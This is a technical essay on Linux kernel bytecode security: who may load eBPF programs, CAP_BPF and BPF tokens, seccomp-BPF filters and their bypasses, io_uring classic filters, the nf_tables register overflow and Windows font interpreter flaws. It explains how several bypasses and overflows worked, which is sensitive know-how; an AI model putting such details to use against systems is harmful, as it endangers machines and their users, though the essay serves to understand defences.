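Jia's group later built its alternative, Rex, and now makes a more modest case for it. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) present it as an option for large programs alongside eBPF, and acknowledge that it adds the Rust toolchain to the trusted computing base. They now object mainly to the effort of satisfying the verifier. In three open-source projects, they found 72 commits where developers rewrote safe programs to get them accepted. The developers of BMC, a cache,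 had to split it into seven BPF programs when two would have been enough in principle.

Rex is not part of the standard kernel. In *Slaying the BPF Verifier*, a talk proposed for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, Gattani (2026) describes a redesign that moves more of the checks from run time to the compiler, and asks kernel developers how they might integrate it. The 2025 version assumes that only users with root privileges install extensions, and it is designed to stop programming mistakes rather than attacks. Jia and colleagues say that eBPF now works on the same assumption in practice.

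## Who is allowed to load eBPF programs

Linux reserved eBPF for root in 2014, opened it to every user in 2015, and since 2021 has by default closed it to ordinary users again. A verifier bug that lets any user take over the machine under the 2015 rule is a much smaller problem under the current default.

### Opening the system call in 2015

The first version of bpf() refused any caller without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a Linux capability that covers much of what root can do. In a code comment, the developers said they would lift this restriction "when security audit is clean". Tracing programs would have to stay restricted, because they can pass kernel data to user space.

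Starovoitov (2015) deleted the comment that October, in the patch that let ordinary users load eBPF programs. His description of the patch lists new verifier rules that keep unprivileged programs from leaking kernel addresses, such as bans on pointer arithmetic and on storing pointers in maps, but doesn't mention an audit. In his example, a filter may add a packet's length to a counter in a map. If it adds the address of the packet's record instead, the verifier rejects the filter, because anyone who can read the map would learn the address.

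At first, ordinary users could load only one program type, the socket filter. It could read the packets reaching a socket and call a few helper functions, such as those for maps, random numbers and the clock. Later they could also load programs that filter a control group's packets, although attaching one required CAP_NET_ADMIN.

Starovoitov argued that socket filters needed no special rights because they only read packets and did much the same job as classic filters. That is true of an eBPF filter only if it follows the rules, and the verifier has to ensure that it does. A classic filter cannot refer to a kernel address, but an eBPF filter holds real pointers and is safe only if the verifier has checked them correctly. The exploits for CVE-2017-16995, the sign-extension error, needed no more access than loading a socket filter requires.

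The patch also added a switch, kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled. An administrator could set it to 1 to bar ordinary users from eBPF until the next reboot. Hannes Frederic Sowa, who reviewed the patch, wanted finer control, so that a hosting company could allow eBPF in its own containers and deny it to its customers. Another reviewer suggested a capability for this purpose, and Linux added one almost five years later.

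### The argument over hostile programs

Spectre changed the maintainers' view of unprivileged eBPF. In August 2019 developers were discussing a proposal by Song Liu of Facebook for a special file, /dev/bpf, that would let chosen processes use eBPF without being root. Starovoitov wrote that "unprivileged BPF" meant running arbitrary malicious programs, and that nobody had a use for that. He considered the defences against such programs, including constant blinding and the analysis of mispredicted paths, a lot of complex code without users. He also called Linux "a single user system", since anyone who can log in can become root.

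Kees Cook, a kernel security developer, disagreed on the Linux kernel mailing list. He accepted that probably nobody deliberately feeds eBPF from a web form into the kernel, but thought that somebody does so by accident or exposes a user login on a machine where unprivileged eBPF is enabled. Cook sees security as a matter of degree and thinks it improves when attackers can reach fewer flaws and must chain more of them together.

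Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, wanted containers to be able to run arbitrary code from the internet. He pointed to Sandstorm, a platform that ran whole applications from untrusted customers in containers, and could recall only one bug that would have let a customer escape. Starovoitov replied on the Linux kernel mailing list that side channels had stalled the work on secure containers. He was confident that the developers had patched every known hole in unprivileged eBPF, but thought they should work on something else while new hardware flaws kept appearing. Asked whether normal users would get BPF filtering, he answered "yes, but not soon".

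### CAP_BPF

The developers instead added CAP_BPF in Linux 5.8, which allows the use of eBPF without full administrator rights. Starovoitov (2020), in *[PATCH v7 bpf-next 0/3] Introduce CAP_BPF*, divided the powers as follows.

| Capabilities held | What the process may do |
|---|---|
| CAP_BPF | Create most kinds of map and load a few simple program types |
| CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN | Load networking programs |
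| CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON | Load tracing programs, which can read any kernel memory |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | All of the above, for compatibility with older software |

One aim of CAP_BPF was to isolate eBPF applications from each other. Two processes that both hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN can interfere with each other's programs, even by accident. A process with only CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN cannot detach another process's firewall unless that process has given it the file descriptor. Another aim was to improve testing, because fuzzers had been running as unprivileged users and so never reached the verifier features reserved for root.

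The kernel does almost all of its checks for these capabilities when a process loads a program. Starovoitov compared this to opening a file, after which whoever holds the descriptor can use it without further checks. The older rules also required CAP_NET_ADMIN to attach a networking program, but developers had found several ways around that check.

In the preceding draft, Starovoitov (2020), in *[PATCH v6 bpf-next 1/3] bpf, capability*, described CAP_BPF as harmless on its own. He also wrote that a networking program loaded with CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN can access only packet data and cannot read arbitrary kernel memory. The second claim depends on the verifier. If the verifier accepts an unsafe networking program, the process that loaded it may gain all the access that is supposed to require CAP_PERFMON or CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

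### Off by default

Until 2021, an administrator who turned unprivileged eBPF off could not turn it on again without a reboot, which made "off" an awkward default. In May of that year, Daniel Borkmann submitted a patch that added a third setting, which turns unprivileged eBPF off but lets an administrator turn it back on.

| Value | Ordinary users' access to bpf() | Can an administrator change it later? |
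|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allowed | Yes |
| 1 | Refused | Only by rebooting |
| 2 | Refused | Yes |

Borkmann also added a build option, BPF_UNPRIV_DEFAULT_OFF, which makes a kernel start with the switch at 2. At first, whoever built the kernel had to turn the option on. Gupta (2021), in *[PATCH ebpf v3] bpf*, turned it on by default that October, citing speculative side-channel attacks. An earlier version of his patch would have done so only for processors vulnerable to Spectre. He dropped that condition because the kernel had no uniform way to tell which architectures were affected, so the default also applies to processors without the flaw.

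Ubuntu had just made the same change in its 21.10 release. On 8 March 2022, Ubuntu (2022) extended the change to versions 20.04, 18.04 and 16.04, which many servers still ran. The immediate reason was Branch History Injection, which at the time was only known to work through unprivileged eBPF. Ubuntu also cited the history of eBPF vulnerabilities that let ordinary users gain higher privileges.

Red Hat's default kernel also prevents ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, administrators who try to set the switch back to 0 get an error, according to Red Hat's *How to change the value of "kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled" sysctl?*. The kernel behaves this way when the switch is set to 1.

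The switch originally blocked every bpf() command. This was inconvenient for applications in which a privileged process loads a program and a less privileged one reads its results. Alan Maguire of Oracle narrowed the switch in May 2022. Since Linux 5.19, the less privileged process can read events and change settings in existing maps, but it still cannot load programs or create maps.

### Delegating eBPF to a container

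Many containers run in a user namespace, where a process can be root over the container's own resources without having any power over the host. CAP_BPF cannot be limited to a namespace in this way. Nakryiko (2024), in *[PATCH v2 bpf-next 00/30] BPF token*, explains that a tracing program can read arbitrary memory, and the kernel cannot confine it to the memory of one container's processes. A process that holds CAP_BPF only inside its namespace therefore cannot load tracing programs.

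The BPF token, added in Linux 6.9, lets a privileged process on the host make an exception. According to eBPF Docs' *BPF Token*, a process in the container opens an instance of the BPF file system, a special file system for BPF objects, and sends it to the container manager on the host. The manager chooses which bpf() commands, map types, program types and attachment types to delegate, mounts the file system and sends it back. The container's process then creates a token from it and presents the token with each bpf() call. The token makes the kernel accept capabilities that the process holds inside its namespace. The process still needs those capabilities, and the token works only in that namespace.

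Andrii Nakryiko, who wrote the patches, stressed that the token is for trusted applications and does not bring back unprivileged eBPF. During the 2023 review, Toke Høiland-Jørgensen of Red Hat asked why a trusted application needed a user namespace. Nakryiko answered that trusted programs have bugs too, and the namespace still limits the damage they can do outside BPF.

Christian Brauner, another reviewer, objected on the Linux kernel mailing list that the token was a second system of delegation on top of user namespaces. He expected the complexity to become a liability if every part of the kernel invented its own system. Nakryiko responded by moving the delegation settings into the BPF file system, which belongs to a specific user namespace. Starovoitov merged that version in January 2024 with Brauner's approval.

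Lutomirski (2023), in *[PATCH v2 bpf-next 00/18] BPF token*, asked who decides whether to trust a BPF program. In a large organisation, different people write the program, build the container, run the machines and certify that the service obeys privacy law. He argued that somebody should read each program and approve it for a particular use, and that the kernel should grant exactly that permission. The proposed token instead granted permission to "read all kernel memory". He suggested controlling which programs a process may load, or setting tighter limits on what programs can access.

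The final version partly addresses his point. A host can refuse to delegate tracing programs, and a Linux security module can impose finer rules. But the token's own settings allow programs only by type, so a container that may load one tracing program may load any other. Nakryiko left it to each installation to establish trust, for example through code review or signatures.

### Is eBPF a sandbox?

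By 2023 Starovoitov was arguing that BPF is not a sandbox. In a talk reported by Edge, he said that a sandbox has to run code whose purpose it doesn't know, whereas the kernel knows the intent of a BPF program beforehand. Only two of the 32 program types had ever been open to ordinary users, and he estimated that those two had fewer than five users. He also said that CAP_BPF was meant to work like CAP_SYS_MODULE, so people should expect that a verifier bug could let a BPF program crash the kernel, as a module can. He complained that each such bug gets a CVE number instead.

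This is a weaker promise than his 2020 description of CAP_BPF as harmless on its own. A reader commenting on the report argued that if the verifier is a security boundary, a malicious program that gets past it is a security hole. If it is not, the reader said, then lockdown, a kernel mode that stops even root from loading unsigned modules, should also block BPF programs that the kernel cannot authenticate.

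Some researchers still want to open eBPF to everyone. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (Lim, Han and Pasquier, 2023) proposes SandBPF, which confines a program's memory accesses while it runs, so that a program the verifier wrongly accepted still cannot reach the rest of the kernel. An early prototype slowed web server benchmarks by up to 10%. *SafeBPF* uses the same idea in addition to the verifier, and presents unprivileged programs as the ones that would benefit most. However, SandBPF does not try to stop side-channel attacks, which were the maintainers' main reason for giving up on letting ordinary users load programs.

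### A proposal to stop all loading after start-up

On 31 December 2025 Maciej Żenczykowski, an engineer at Google, proposed to go further and add a switch that stops anyone, including root, from loading new eBPF programs. Once an administrator set the switch, disable_bpf_prog_load, to 1, every attempt to load a program would fail until the machine restarted (Żenczykowski, in *[PATCH bpf] bpf*).

Żenczykowski did not think the verifier and the JIT compilers would ever be completely secure, and saw blocking program loads as the only sure protection. He designed the switch for verified boot, in which a device starts only from signed software. The device would load its eBPF programs early, then block further eBPF loads before it connected to a network or opened a user's files. Only programs from the signed system could then run, which he said had always been a requirement for eBPF on Android.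 Classic filters would keep working, because tcpdump and seccomp need them while the device is running and because, he said, experience shows they are "much less dangerous".

Starovoitov rejected the patch within an hour. He wrote that the existing switch already limited loading to holders of CAP_BPF, and he suspected that Google wanted a workaround for old Android kernels that it could not update quickly. Żenczykowski denied this and said the existing switch was not enough. It cannot stop processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, some of which Android needs, and it also prevents less privileged system services from creating maps, which they have to do while the device runs.

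In his second reply, on the Linux kernel mailing list, Starovoitov defended the block on maps because maps had had bugs too. He said he could not recommend a design that distrusted root but let unprivileged processes create maps, and he suggested security modules or the BPF token instead. Żenczykowski replied on 3 January that the services were signed system software under tight restrictions of their own, and that map code is much easier to test than the verifier. He added that Google did not fully trust even the kernel. He believed that on some devices a layer beneath the kernel audits all new executable kernel memory, and said that BPF makes this auditing difficult. He also said that security modules written in BPF, the kind Starovoitov had suggested, had failed to attach on some kernel configurations when he last checked.

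The archived discussion ends there, with the patch marked as needing changes. The two men disagreed about whether a verifier bug can help an attacker who already has privileges. If root already controls the kernel, as Starovoitov assumed, an attacker with root gains nothing from the bug. But on a phone with verified boot, the manufacturer tries to keep the kernel intact even when an attacker has taken over a privileged process, so the same bug removes a layer of protection.

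### What the restriction achieved

Barring ordinary users from loading eBPF programs protected most machines against attacks by those users, even through bugs nobody had found yet. In August 2025, oss-security (2025) warned of newly reported eBPF vulnerabilities. The distributions had not yet received the details, but they could still advise that keeping `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled` at 1 or 2 fully removed the exposure. Likewise, when the mistake behind CVE-2026-31413 reached stable kernels in February 2026, ordinary users on machines with default settings could not load a program to exploit it.

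Severity ratings reflect this restriction. CVE-2026-43070, the byte-swap error, has a score of 7.8 in the CVE record but 6.4 from Red Hat. Most of the gap comes from the restriction, because changing only the required privileges from low to high in the standard scoring formula lowers 7.8 to 6.7. The rest comes from Red Hat's judgement that the attack is more complex. Red Hat also cites the restriction for rating CVE-2026-53081, the pruning error, "Moderate", although the CVE Program scores it at 7.8. For CVE-2026-45903, the missing helper flags, Red Hat notes that only privileged users can abuse the flaw under the default setting.

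Other ratings are less clear evidence. Red Hat's bug tracker rates CVE-2026-72111 as medium, though OSV scored it at 8.8, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31526 kernel* (2026) gives the same rating to an error in the verifier's checks on locks. The restriction may explain these medium ratings, but the ratings alone do not show that it does. The distributor SUSE rates a mistake in one helper's declared arguments as "important". A lower score doesn't mean the bug is less serious, since an administrator who sets the switch to 0 restores the old exposure.

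The restriction gives little protection to machines that use eBPF heavily. Cilium and many monitoring tools need to load programs, so an attacker who takes over one of their processes can load them too. If the process has CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host, a verifier bug may give the attacker little additional power. If it has only CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN, or a token that covers networking programs, the verifier still protects the host's kernel from the attacker. For CVE-2026-43009, the missed atomic instruction, Red Hat specifically advises such platforms to install kernel updates.

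## Seccomp-BPF, a filter language with much less in it

Ordinary users on most Linux systems can no longer load eBPF programs, but they can still load filters written in the older language, classic BPF. The kernel's seccomp feature uses these filters to let a process give up system calls for itself and every process it starts.

The kernel offers several hundred system calls, any of which may expose a kernel bug, and most applications never use many of them. A program that only converts images has no reason to start other programs, so its developer can make it give up the system call for doing so before it opens its first file. An attacker who takes over the program with a malicious image then can't make the call either. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes such filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes, not a sandbox by itself.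 *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists Android, Docker, Kubernetes and the service manager systemd among the users of seccomp filtering.

### What a filter reads and returns

The first version of seccomp allowed a process only four system calls, for reading, writing, exiting and returning from a signal handler. Since Linux 3.5, a process can supply its own filter instead. Each time the process makes a system call, the kernel fills in a 64-byte record and runs the filter on it. The Linux man page *seccomp(2)* documents the record's layout.

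| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Number of the system call |
| 4–7 | Architecture, which determines how to read the number |
| 8–15 | Address of the instruction that made the call |
| 16–63 | Six arguments of eight bytes each |

The filter returns a 32-bit number. Its upper half selects an action, and its lower half carries a detail such as an error number. From strictest to most lenient, the kernel can kill the process, kill only the thread that made the call, send the thread a signal, make the call fail with an error number, pass the decision to a supervising process, notify a tracer such as a debugger, allow the call and log it, or allow it without logging. If the number matches none of these actions, kernels since 4.14 kill the process.

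A process can add more filters if its existing ones allow the call that does so. The kernel then runs all of them on every system call and applies the strictest result. Filters stay in place when the process starts a different program, and nobody can remove them while the process is running. An attacker who takes over the process therefore can't regain a blocked call, even by adding filters.

### A filter in eight instructions

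The manual's example filter makes one chosen call fail. Here the call is execve, number 59, which starts another program. In plain notation, with A for the working register:

```
1   A = architecture
2   if A is not x86-64, go to 8
3   A = number of the system call
4   if A > 0x3fffffff, go to 8
5   if A is not 59, go to 7
6   return "fail with error 99"
7   return "allow"
8   return "kill the process"
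```

If a user tries to run the command whoami under this filter, the execve call fails with error 99 and whoami never starts.

Instruction 4 deals with x32, a second calling convention on the same processors. Calls made through x32 have the same architecture value as x86-64 calls, but bit 30 of the system call number is set. Without instruction 4, a process could start a program through x32, because the number would not equal 59 and instruction 7 would allow the call.

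### How the kernel checks a filter

A classic BPF instruction has an operation code, two jump distances and a constant. The distances cannot be negative, so a filter can only jump forwards and no instruction runs twice. A filter can have at most 4,096 instructions, and all the filters on a thread can have at most 32,768 together, so the filters always finish.

The kernel first applies its general check for classic BPF, which makes sure that every jump lands inside the filter, that the last instruction is a return, and that the filter never reads one of its 16 scratch slots before writing it. The checker keeps one bit per slot to record whether it has been written. Where two paths meet, a slot counts as written only if both paths wrote it. Jumps only go forward, so the checker has already processed every jump to an instruction by the time it reaches that instruction, and one pass from top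 to bottom is enough.

Seccomp's own check is also a single loop, which compares each instruction with a fixed list of about 40 permitted operations and rejects the filter if any instruction is not on the list. A load from the record must also use an offset that is below 64 and divisible by four.

| Requirement | Check on a seccomp filter | Work for the eBPF verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Memory accesses stay in bounds | Compare a constant with a limit | Track the type and possible range of every pointer |
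| No reads of leftover data | Keep 16 bits | Track every register and stack slot |
| The program ends | Allow no backward jumps | Simulate the program, up to a million instructions |
| Calls into the kernel are safe | Allow no calls | Match each call with a declaration |

In a seccomp filter, every load and store instruction gives its position as a constant. Filters can do arithmetic, but they can't use the result as an address, so the checker doesn't need to estimate it. A miscalculation can only produce a wrong verdict on a system call. The checker doesn't track ranges of possible values or skip paths, so it can't make the errors behind CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2023-2163.

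After the check, the kernel converts the filter to eBPF instructions and usually passes them to the JIT compiler, without running the verifier. An error in the JIT compiler can therefore still affect seccomp. But the two translation errors described earlier needed features that classic filters lack. The LoongArch error required a call to a subprogram, and the x86 error required a backward jump.

### Why ordinary users may load these filters

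The setting that bars ordinary users from eBPF applies to the bpf() system call, so it doesn't affect seccomp filters, which are loaded through a different call. A seccomp filter has no access to kernel pointers, maps or helpers. It can read only the details of system calls made by the process that loaded it or by that process's children.

The small record that seccomp filters read matters as much as their small language. Classic filters on network sockets use much the same instructions but read packets. In June 2026 the kernel developers restricted such filters on TCP connections to users with CAP_NET_ADMIN. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53236* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, an ordinary user could have used a filter to learn a connection's sequence numbers, which TCP uses to keep data in order.

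Before an ordinary user can load a seccomp filter, the process must also set a flag, no_new_privs, which stops it and its children from gaining privileges by starting a program. Otherwise a user could attach a filter and then start a program that runs as root. Some of these programs call setuid early on to give up root's powers. The filter could make that call return 0, which means success, without carrying it out, and the rest of the program would run with root's powers, which its developer didn't intend. Checking the bytecode could not prevent this, because such a filter obeys every rule of the language.

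### What the small language costs

When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the address of the file's name. A seccomp filter can read the address but not the name, so it can't allow files in one directory and refuse the rest. Seccomp's developers didn't let filters follow pointers because another thread could change the name after the filter approved it and before the kernel used it.

Filters also keep no record of earlier calls. A container runtime, the program that sets up a container, typically installs the filter while it still has the privileges to do so, drops those privileges, and then starts the container's application with exec. The filter has to allow that exec, and because it can't record that the exec has happened, it allows exec for as long as the container runs, even if the application never needs it.

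Jia and colleagues measured a similar loss in six server programs. Memcached, a data cache, uses 45 different system calls while starting up and 83 while serving requests. Some are used in both phases, so the total is 101. Later filters can only remove calls, so the first one must allow all 101. A filter that could remember the phase would allow 45 during start-up, 55% fewer. In the other five programs the reduction was between 34% and 55%. *SysComb* (2026) points to a related problem in complex software, where every component is allowed all the calls that any component needs.

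Long lists of calls slow filters down, though much of the delay came from the tools that generate the filters. In the same experiments, a trivial system call took 244 processor cycles without a filter and 493 with a classic filter in the default style of libseccomp, the usual library for writing filters. When libseccomp arranged the same policy as a binary search, the call took 329 cycles, about the same as the 332 it took with an eBPF filter.

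The remaining risk is a mistake in the policy itself. The kernel documentation calls a missing architecture check the biggest pitfall. On x86-64, call 11 releases memory, but in the 32-bit numbering that the same processor accepts, call 11 is execve, which runs a new program. A filter that allows call 11 without checking the architecture allows both.

A program can also bypass a filter through a call's arguments. If the kernel expects a 32-bit argument, it ignores the upper half of the register, but the filter's record contains all 64 bits. A filter that refuses 5 will therefore let 2³² + 5 through, and the kernel will act on 5. The manual recommends listing what to allow rather than what to refuse, which prevents this bypass. But an allow list can break a working program when a library changes which calls it makes. In version 2.26 of glibc, the standard C library, the function for opening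 files switched from the call open to openat, so a filter that allowed only open would have stopped programs from opening files after the update.

### Failures in and around the filters

Several known seccomp bypasses used process tracing, which debuggers use to control other processes. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel ran the filters first and notified the tracer afterwards. The tracer could then replace the approved call with a different one, and the kernel did not rerun the filters. A sandboxed process with permission to trace another could escape this way (CVE-2019-2054).

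CVE-2022-30594 involved an option that lets a tracer suspend another process's filters. The option is intended for privileged tools that save and restore running containers. The kernel checked for the required privileges when a tracer set the option after attaching to a process, but not when it did so while attaching. Linux 5.17.2 fixed this. In both cases the filters returned the right results, but the tracing code let processes bypass them.

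Another failure involved system call numbers. Until Linux 5.4, the kernel wrongly accepted some x32 call numbers without the x32 mark. A process could therefore reach the tracing call ptrace through number 521 and bypass a filter that refused only 101, ptrace's normal number on x86-64.

The check on classic filters has failed too. Before seccomp accepted filters, CVE-2010-4158 let an ordinary user's socket filter read scratch slots it had never written, exposing leftover data from kernel memory. The kernel's check on scratch slots fixes this. Unlike many of the verifier's errors, the bug did not let a filter write outside its own memory.

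### The dispute over eBPF for seccomp

Developers have repeatedly asked for eBPF filters. When Sargun Dhillon submitted patches in February 2018, Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, replied that seccomp "shouldn't need it" and that he would keep classic BPF until somebody gave an overwhelmingly good reason to change. Dhillon had left out maps, so his filters, like classic ones, could not keep state. Andersen (2018), in *[PATCH net-next 0/3] eBPF Seccomp filters*, quotes Cook's concern that maps would create side channels between processes that should be isolated.

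The question came up again a year later. Cook argued that many verifier bugs could not have been reached through seccomp, which accepts only part of even the classic language. He added that seccomp filters could not supply the leaking code for a Spectre attack. The attacks of 2025 did use seccomp filters, but to shape the branch history. Lutomirski (2019), in *bpf, seccomp*, thought that much better performance might justify eBPF. He worried, however, that because some programs load filters from inside a sandbox, the sandbox would have to let untrusted code load eBPF programs.

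YiFei Zhu's patches of May 2021 came with concrete uses, such as allowing exec only once. Lutomirski (2021), in *[RFC PATCH bpf-next seccomp 00/12] eBPF seccomp filters*, favoured the eBPF language but doubted that filters should keep state, and was even less convinced that they should read a process's memory. He valued seccomp because developers can easily understand the whole implementation and because it works for users with no privileges. He also suggested that a supervising process could replace a filter after the first exec, which would need no new filter language.

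Cook (2021), in *[RFC PATCH bpf-next seccomp 00/12] eBPF seccomp filters*, turned the proposal down because eBPF had no workable plan for unprivileged users and because he considered its rate of security flaws far too high for something that sandboxes depend on. He had searched the kernel's BPF fixes for words such as "overflow", "leak" and "escalate", and found 13 in 2017, 16 in 2018, 18 in 2019 and 12 in 2020. The search is crude, since it also catches ordinary memory leaks and misses fixes described in other words. But his argument doesn't depend on an exact count, because an attacker confined by seccomp looks for any kernel flaw they can reach, and eBPF filters would expose the verifier to them.

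Jia and Zhu's 2023 paper developed the patches into a full design that gives filters ten helpers, several of them new. The existing helper for storing data about a process requires a pointer to the kernel's record of that process, and a malicious filter could follow the links in that record to other processes. The new version takes no pointer and finds the right record itself. To let a filter inspect a file name safely, a helper either copies the name into memory only the kernel can access or makes the original unwritable until the system call ends.

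The paper's filters keep state from one call to the next, and the researchers tested them against seven vulnerabilities. One was CVE-2016-0728, a kernel bug that attackers triggered by repeating the same keyctl call, which manages cryptographic keys, until a counter overflowed. Most applications need that call only once or twice, so a filter that counts calls can refuse the rest. Other filters blocked a suspicious sequence of calls, or made two calls take turns when running them at once would trigger a bug.

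They accept that bugs in the verifier and the JIT compilers could let attackers exploit eBPF filters, and that classic filters probably have fewer such bugs. They argue that formal proofs will make unprivileged eBPF safe in the long run. In the same year, Jia was also the lead author of the paper arguing that verification of kernel extensions is untenable. For more immediate protection, the design includes a setting that reserves eBPF filters for processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Most container systems run as root, so they could still use these filters. The setting would meet much of Cook's objection but give up one of the two properties that Lutomirski wanted to keep.

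The maintainers did not adopt the design. *SysComb*, from August 2026, still describes seccomp filters as stateless and uses eBPF separately for finer control.

### Classic filters for io_uring

In 2026 kernel developers had to choose a filter language again, this time for io_uring. It lets an application place requests, such as opening a file, in a queue in memory shared with the kernel. The kernel carries them out without a separate system call for each, so seccomp can't filter them. Corbet (2026) explains in *Task-level io_uring restrictions* that applications that rely on seccomp therefore disabled io_uring entirely.

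Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, added filters for individual types of request, and Linus Torvalds merged them on 10 February. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, says he chose classic BPF because containers often restrict eBPF, and he adds in his patch notes that any user can load classic filters.

The new io_uring filters follow seccomp's pattern. Each returns 1 to allow a request or 0 to refuse it, and a request proceeds only if every filter allows it. Child processes inherit the filters and can only make them stricter. The checking function in Axboe (2026), in *[PATCH 1/7] io_uring* is one loop of about 70 lines with a list of permitted operations. It runs after the general check for classic BPF.

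Io_uring filters can also inspect some data behind pointers. The kernel copies a request's data into its own memory before running the filter, so the application can no longer change what the filter reads. For example, a filter can check the options for opening a file or the kind of network socket an application wants. This required no new instructions in the filter language, because the kernel places the copied values in the filter's record.

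But the record now varies with the type of request. A day after the merge, Axboe (2026), in *[PATCHSET 0/2] cBPF filter API adjustment*, addressed Christian Brauner's question about what would happen if an application and the kernel disagreed on the size of this extra data. The developers changed the interface so the application states the size it expects. Later, a test on pre-release versions of Linux 7.0 triggered a kernel warning after a root user registered a filter. The report, *[BUG] WARNING in io_ring_exit_work (io_uring.c:2187) via IORING_REGISTER_BPF_FILTER*, places the fault in the code that dismantles a queue, where the filters were still attached, not in the check on the filter.

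## Bytecode in other parts of Linux and in Windows

Seccomp and io_uring took their language and part of their checking code from classic BPF, so they are weak evidence about kernel bytecode in general. The Linux firewall and the fonts that Windows formerly interpreted in its kernel have their own languages. Microsoft's version of eBPF shares the Linux language but uses a verifier that different people designed.

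### Firewall rules as small programs

nf_tables is the part of Linux that filters network traffic. A firewall tool translates each rule into a list of expressions, small operations that the kernel runs on a packet one after another. Expressions pass values to each other through 16 registers of four bytes. In plain notation, a rule that drops connections to port 22, which remote logins use, looks like this:

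```
1   reg = protocol number of the packet
2   leave the rule unless reg is 6 (TCP)
3   reg = 2 bytes at offset 2 of the TCP header   (the destination port)
4   leave the rule unless reg is 22
5   verdict = drop
```

Register numbers and lengths are constants in the rule, like the positions in a seccomp filter, so the kernel has no ranges to estimate. When a user loads the rule, the kernel only has to check that each access stays inside the 80-byte register area, which has 16 bytes for the verdict and 64 for data. It multiplies the register's position by four, adds the length of the data, and rejects the rule if the result is more than 80.

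Bouman (2022), in *Linux kernel*, reported that even this check could fail. This is CVE-2022-1015. The kernel did the sum in 32 bits, so a large enough result wrapped around past zero. In Bouman's example the position is 0xfffffff8 and the length is 64:

```
0xfffffff8 × 4     = 0xffffffe0    (the lower 32 bits)
0xffffffe0 + 64    = 32            (wrapped past zero)
32 is at most 80, so the kernel accepts the rule
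position it stores = 0xf8 = 248    (the lower 8 bits)
```

Position 248 starts at byte 992, far beyond the 80-byte area. The registers are on the kernel's stack, so the rule could read and overwrite other data there. Bouman showed that an ordinary user could use this to gain higher privileges.

Earlier kernels did the same calculation safely because they cut the position to eight bits before checking it. They would have calculated 248 × 4 + 64 = 1056 and rejected the rule. Many of the eBPF errors came from attempts to accept more programs, but this bug came from a clean-up in Linux 5.12 that merged the code for reading a register number with the code for checking it. According to the commit's description, which the Linux distribution openEuler reproduces, the compiler would not accept the old eight-bit fields in the new arrangement. The developers replaced them, and from then on the kernel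 discarded the upper bits only after the check. Florian Westphal, a firewall developer, identified this commit in Red Hat's *CVE-2022-1015 kernel* (2022) as the one that made the bug usable.

The fix by Neira Ayuso (2022), in *netfilter*, lists the valid register numbers and rejects all others before the sum takes place.

Bouman reported a second flaw, CVE-2022-1016, at the same time. Since nf_tables appeared in Linux 3.13, the kernel had run rules without first clearing the registers, so a rule could read leftover data, including kernel addresses. The first fix cleared every register on each run, which slowed processing enough to show up in benchmarks. Westphal, in *netfilter*, later replaced this with a check at load time. The kernel now keeps one bit per register and rejects a rule that reads a register before writing it, much as the classic BPF checker does for scratch slots.

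Loading firewall rules normally requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. But many Linux systems let any user create a user namespace and, inside it, a network namespace with its own interfaces and firewall. The user is root there and may load rules, since the rules are supposed to affect only the user's own network. However, all namespaces share the kernel code that runs the rules, so the effects of a memory error in that code may not be confined to that network.

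Red Hat's *CVE-2022-1015* suggests turning off user namespaces, but warns against this on container platforms, which need them. Within months, another flaw let ordinary users write out of bounds, again through user namespaces, according to Launchpad's *netfilter newset OOB write* (2022).

### Fonts in the Windows kernel

A font file can contain programs as well as outlines. Apple's TrueType format, which Windows adopted in 1992, includes a programming language for hinting, which adjusts letters to keep them legible at a height of only a few pixels. In Adobe's Type 1 format, each letter is itself a program, called a charstring, whose instructions draw the outline. Jurczyk (2015), of Google's Project Zero, described the virtual machines that run these programs as Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation.

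Windows ran both kinds in its kernel. Unlike firewall rules, fonts came from strangers, because documents and web pages can carry their own.

In November 2011 attackers used this route to install malware called Duqu. A Word document contained a malformed TrueType font, which corrupted kernel memory because of an insufficient bounds check in the kernel, according to Microsoft's *More information on MS11-087* (2011). This flaw, CVE-2011-3402, is better evidence of the risk of parsing complicated files in the kernel than of the risk of running bytecode there, since Microsoft attributed it to font parsing in general and not to the hinting language.

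The repair also left copies of the faulty code in place. Five months later Microsoft (2012) reported finding the same flaw in Office, the browser plug-in Silverlight, a note viewer and a graphics library that some browsers might use. It had built a tool with its research division to search all its products for copies of vulnerable code.

Jurczyk's own work was on the charstring language itself, as interpreted by the Adobe driver ATMFD.DLL, which Microsoft had included in Windows since Windows 2000. The driver has no verifier. It checks each instruction as it runs, so it doesn't have to predict values, but its programmers had to get the checks right for every instruction.

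The interpreter supported every feature ever included in Adobe's two charstring specifications, even experimental and abandoned ones, in a single function of more than 20 kilobytes. The BLEND instruction, for example, was part of a scheme for mixing several designs of a letter, such as a light and a bold one. Adobe added it to the newer specification in 1998 and removed it in 2000, but the driver still ran it in 2015.

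BLEND takes a number n from the interpreter's stack, which has room for 48 values. It then removes k × n values, where k is the number of designs, and puts n results back. The programmers checked that the stack held enough values and had room for the results, but forgot that n could be negative. The table shows the checks for two designs.

| | n = 10 | n = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Are there k × n values to remove? | 20 needed | −200 needed, so always yes |
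| Is there room for n results? | 10 needed | −100 needed, so always yes |
| Change in the stack position | down by 10 | up by 100 |

The stack position is now far past the end. Before each instruction, the interpreter checked only that the position was not too low, so the font's later instructions could operate on other kernel data. This flaw, CVE-2015-0093, did not affect 64-bit Windows, where the compiled check treated k × n as unsigned. A negative value therefore became an enormous one, and the check rejected it. As in nf_tables, whether the check worked depended on the type of one integer.

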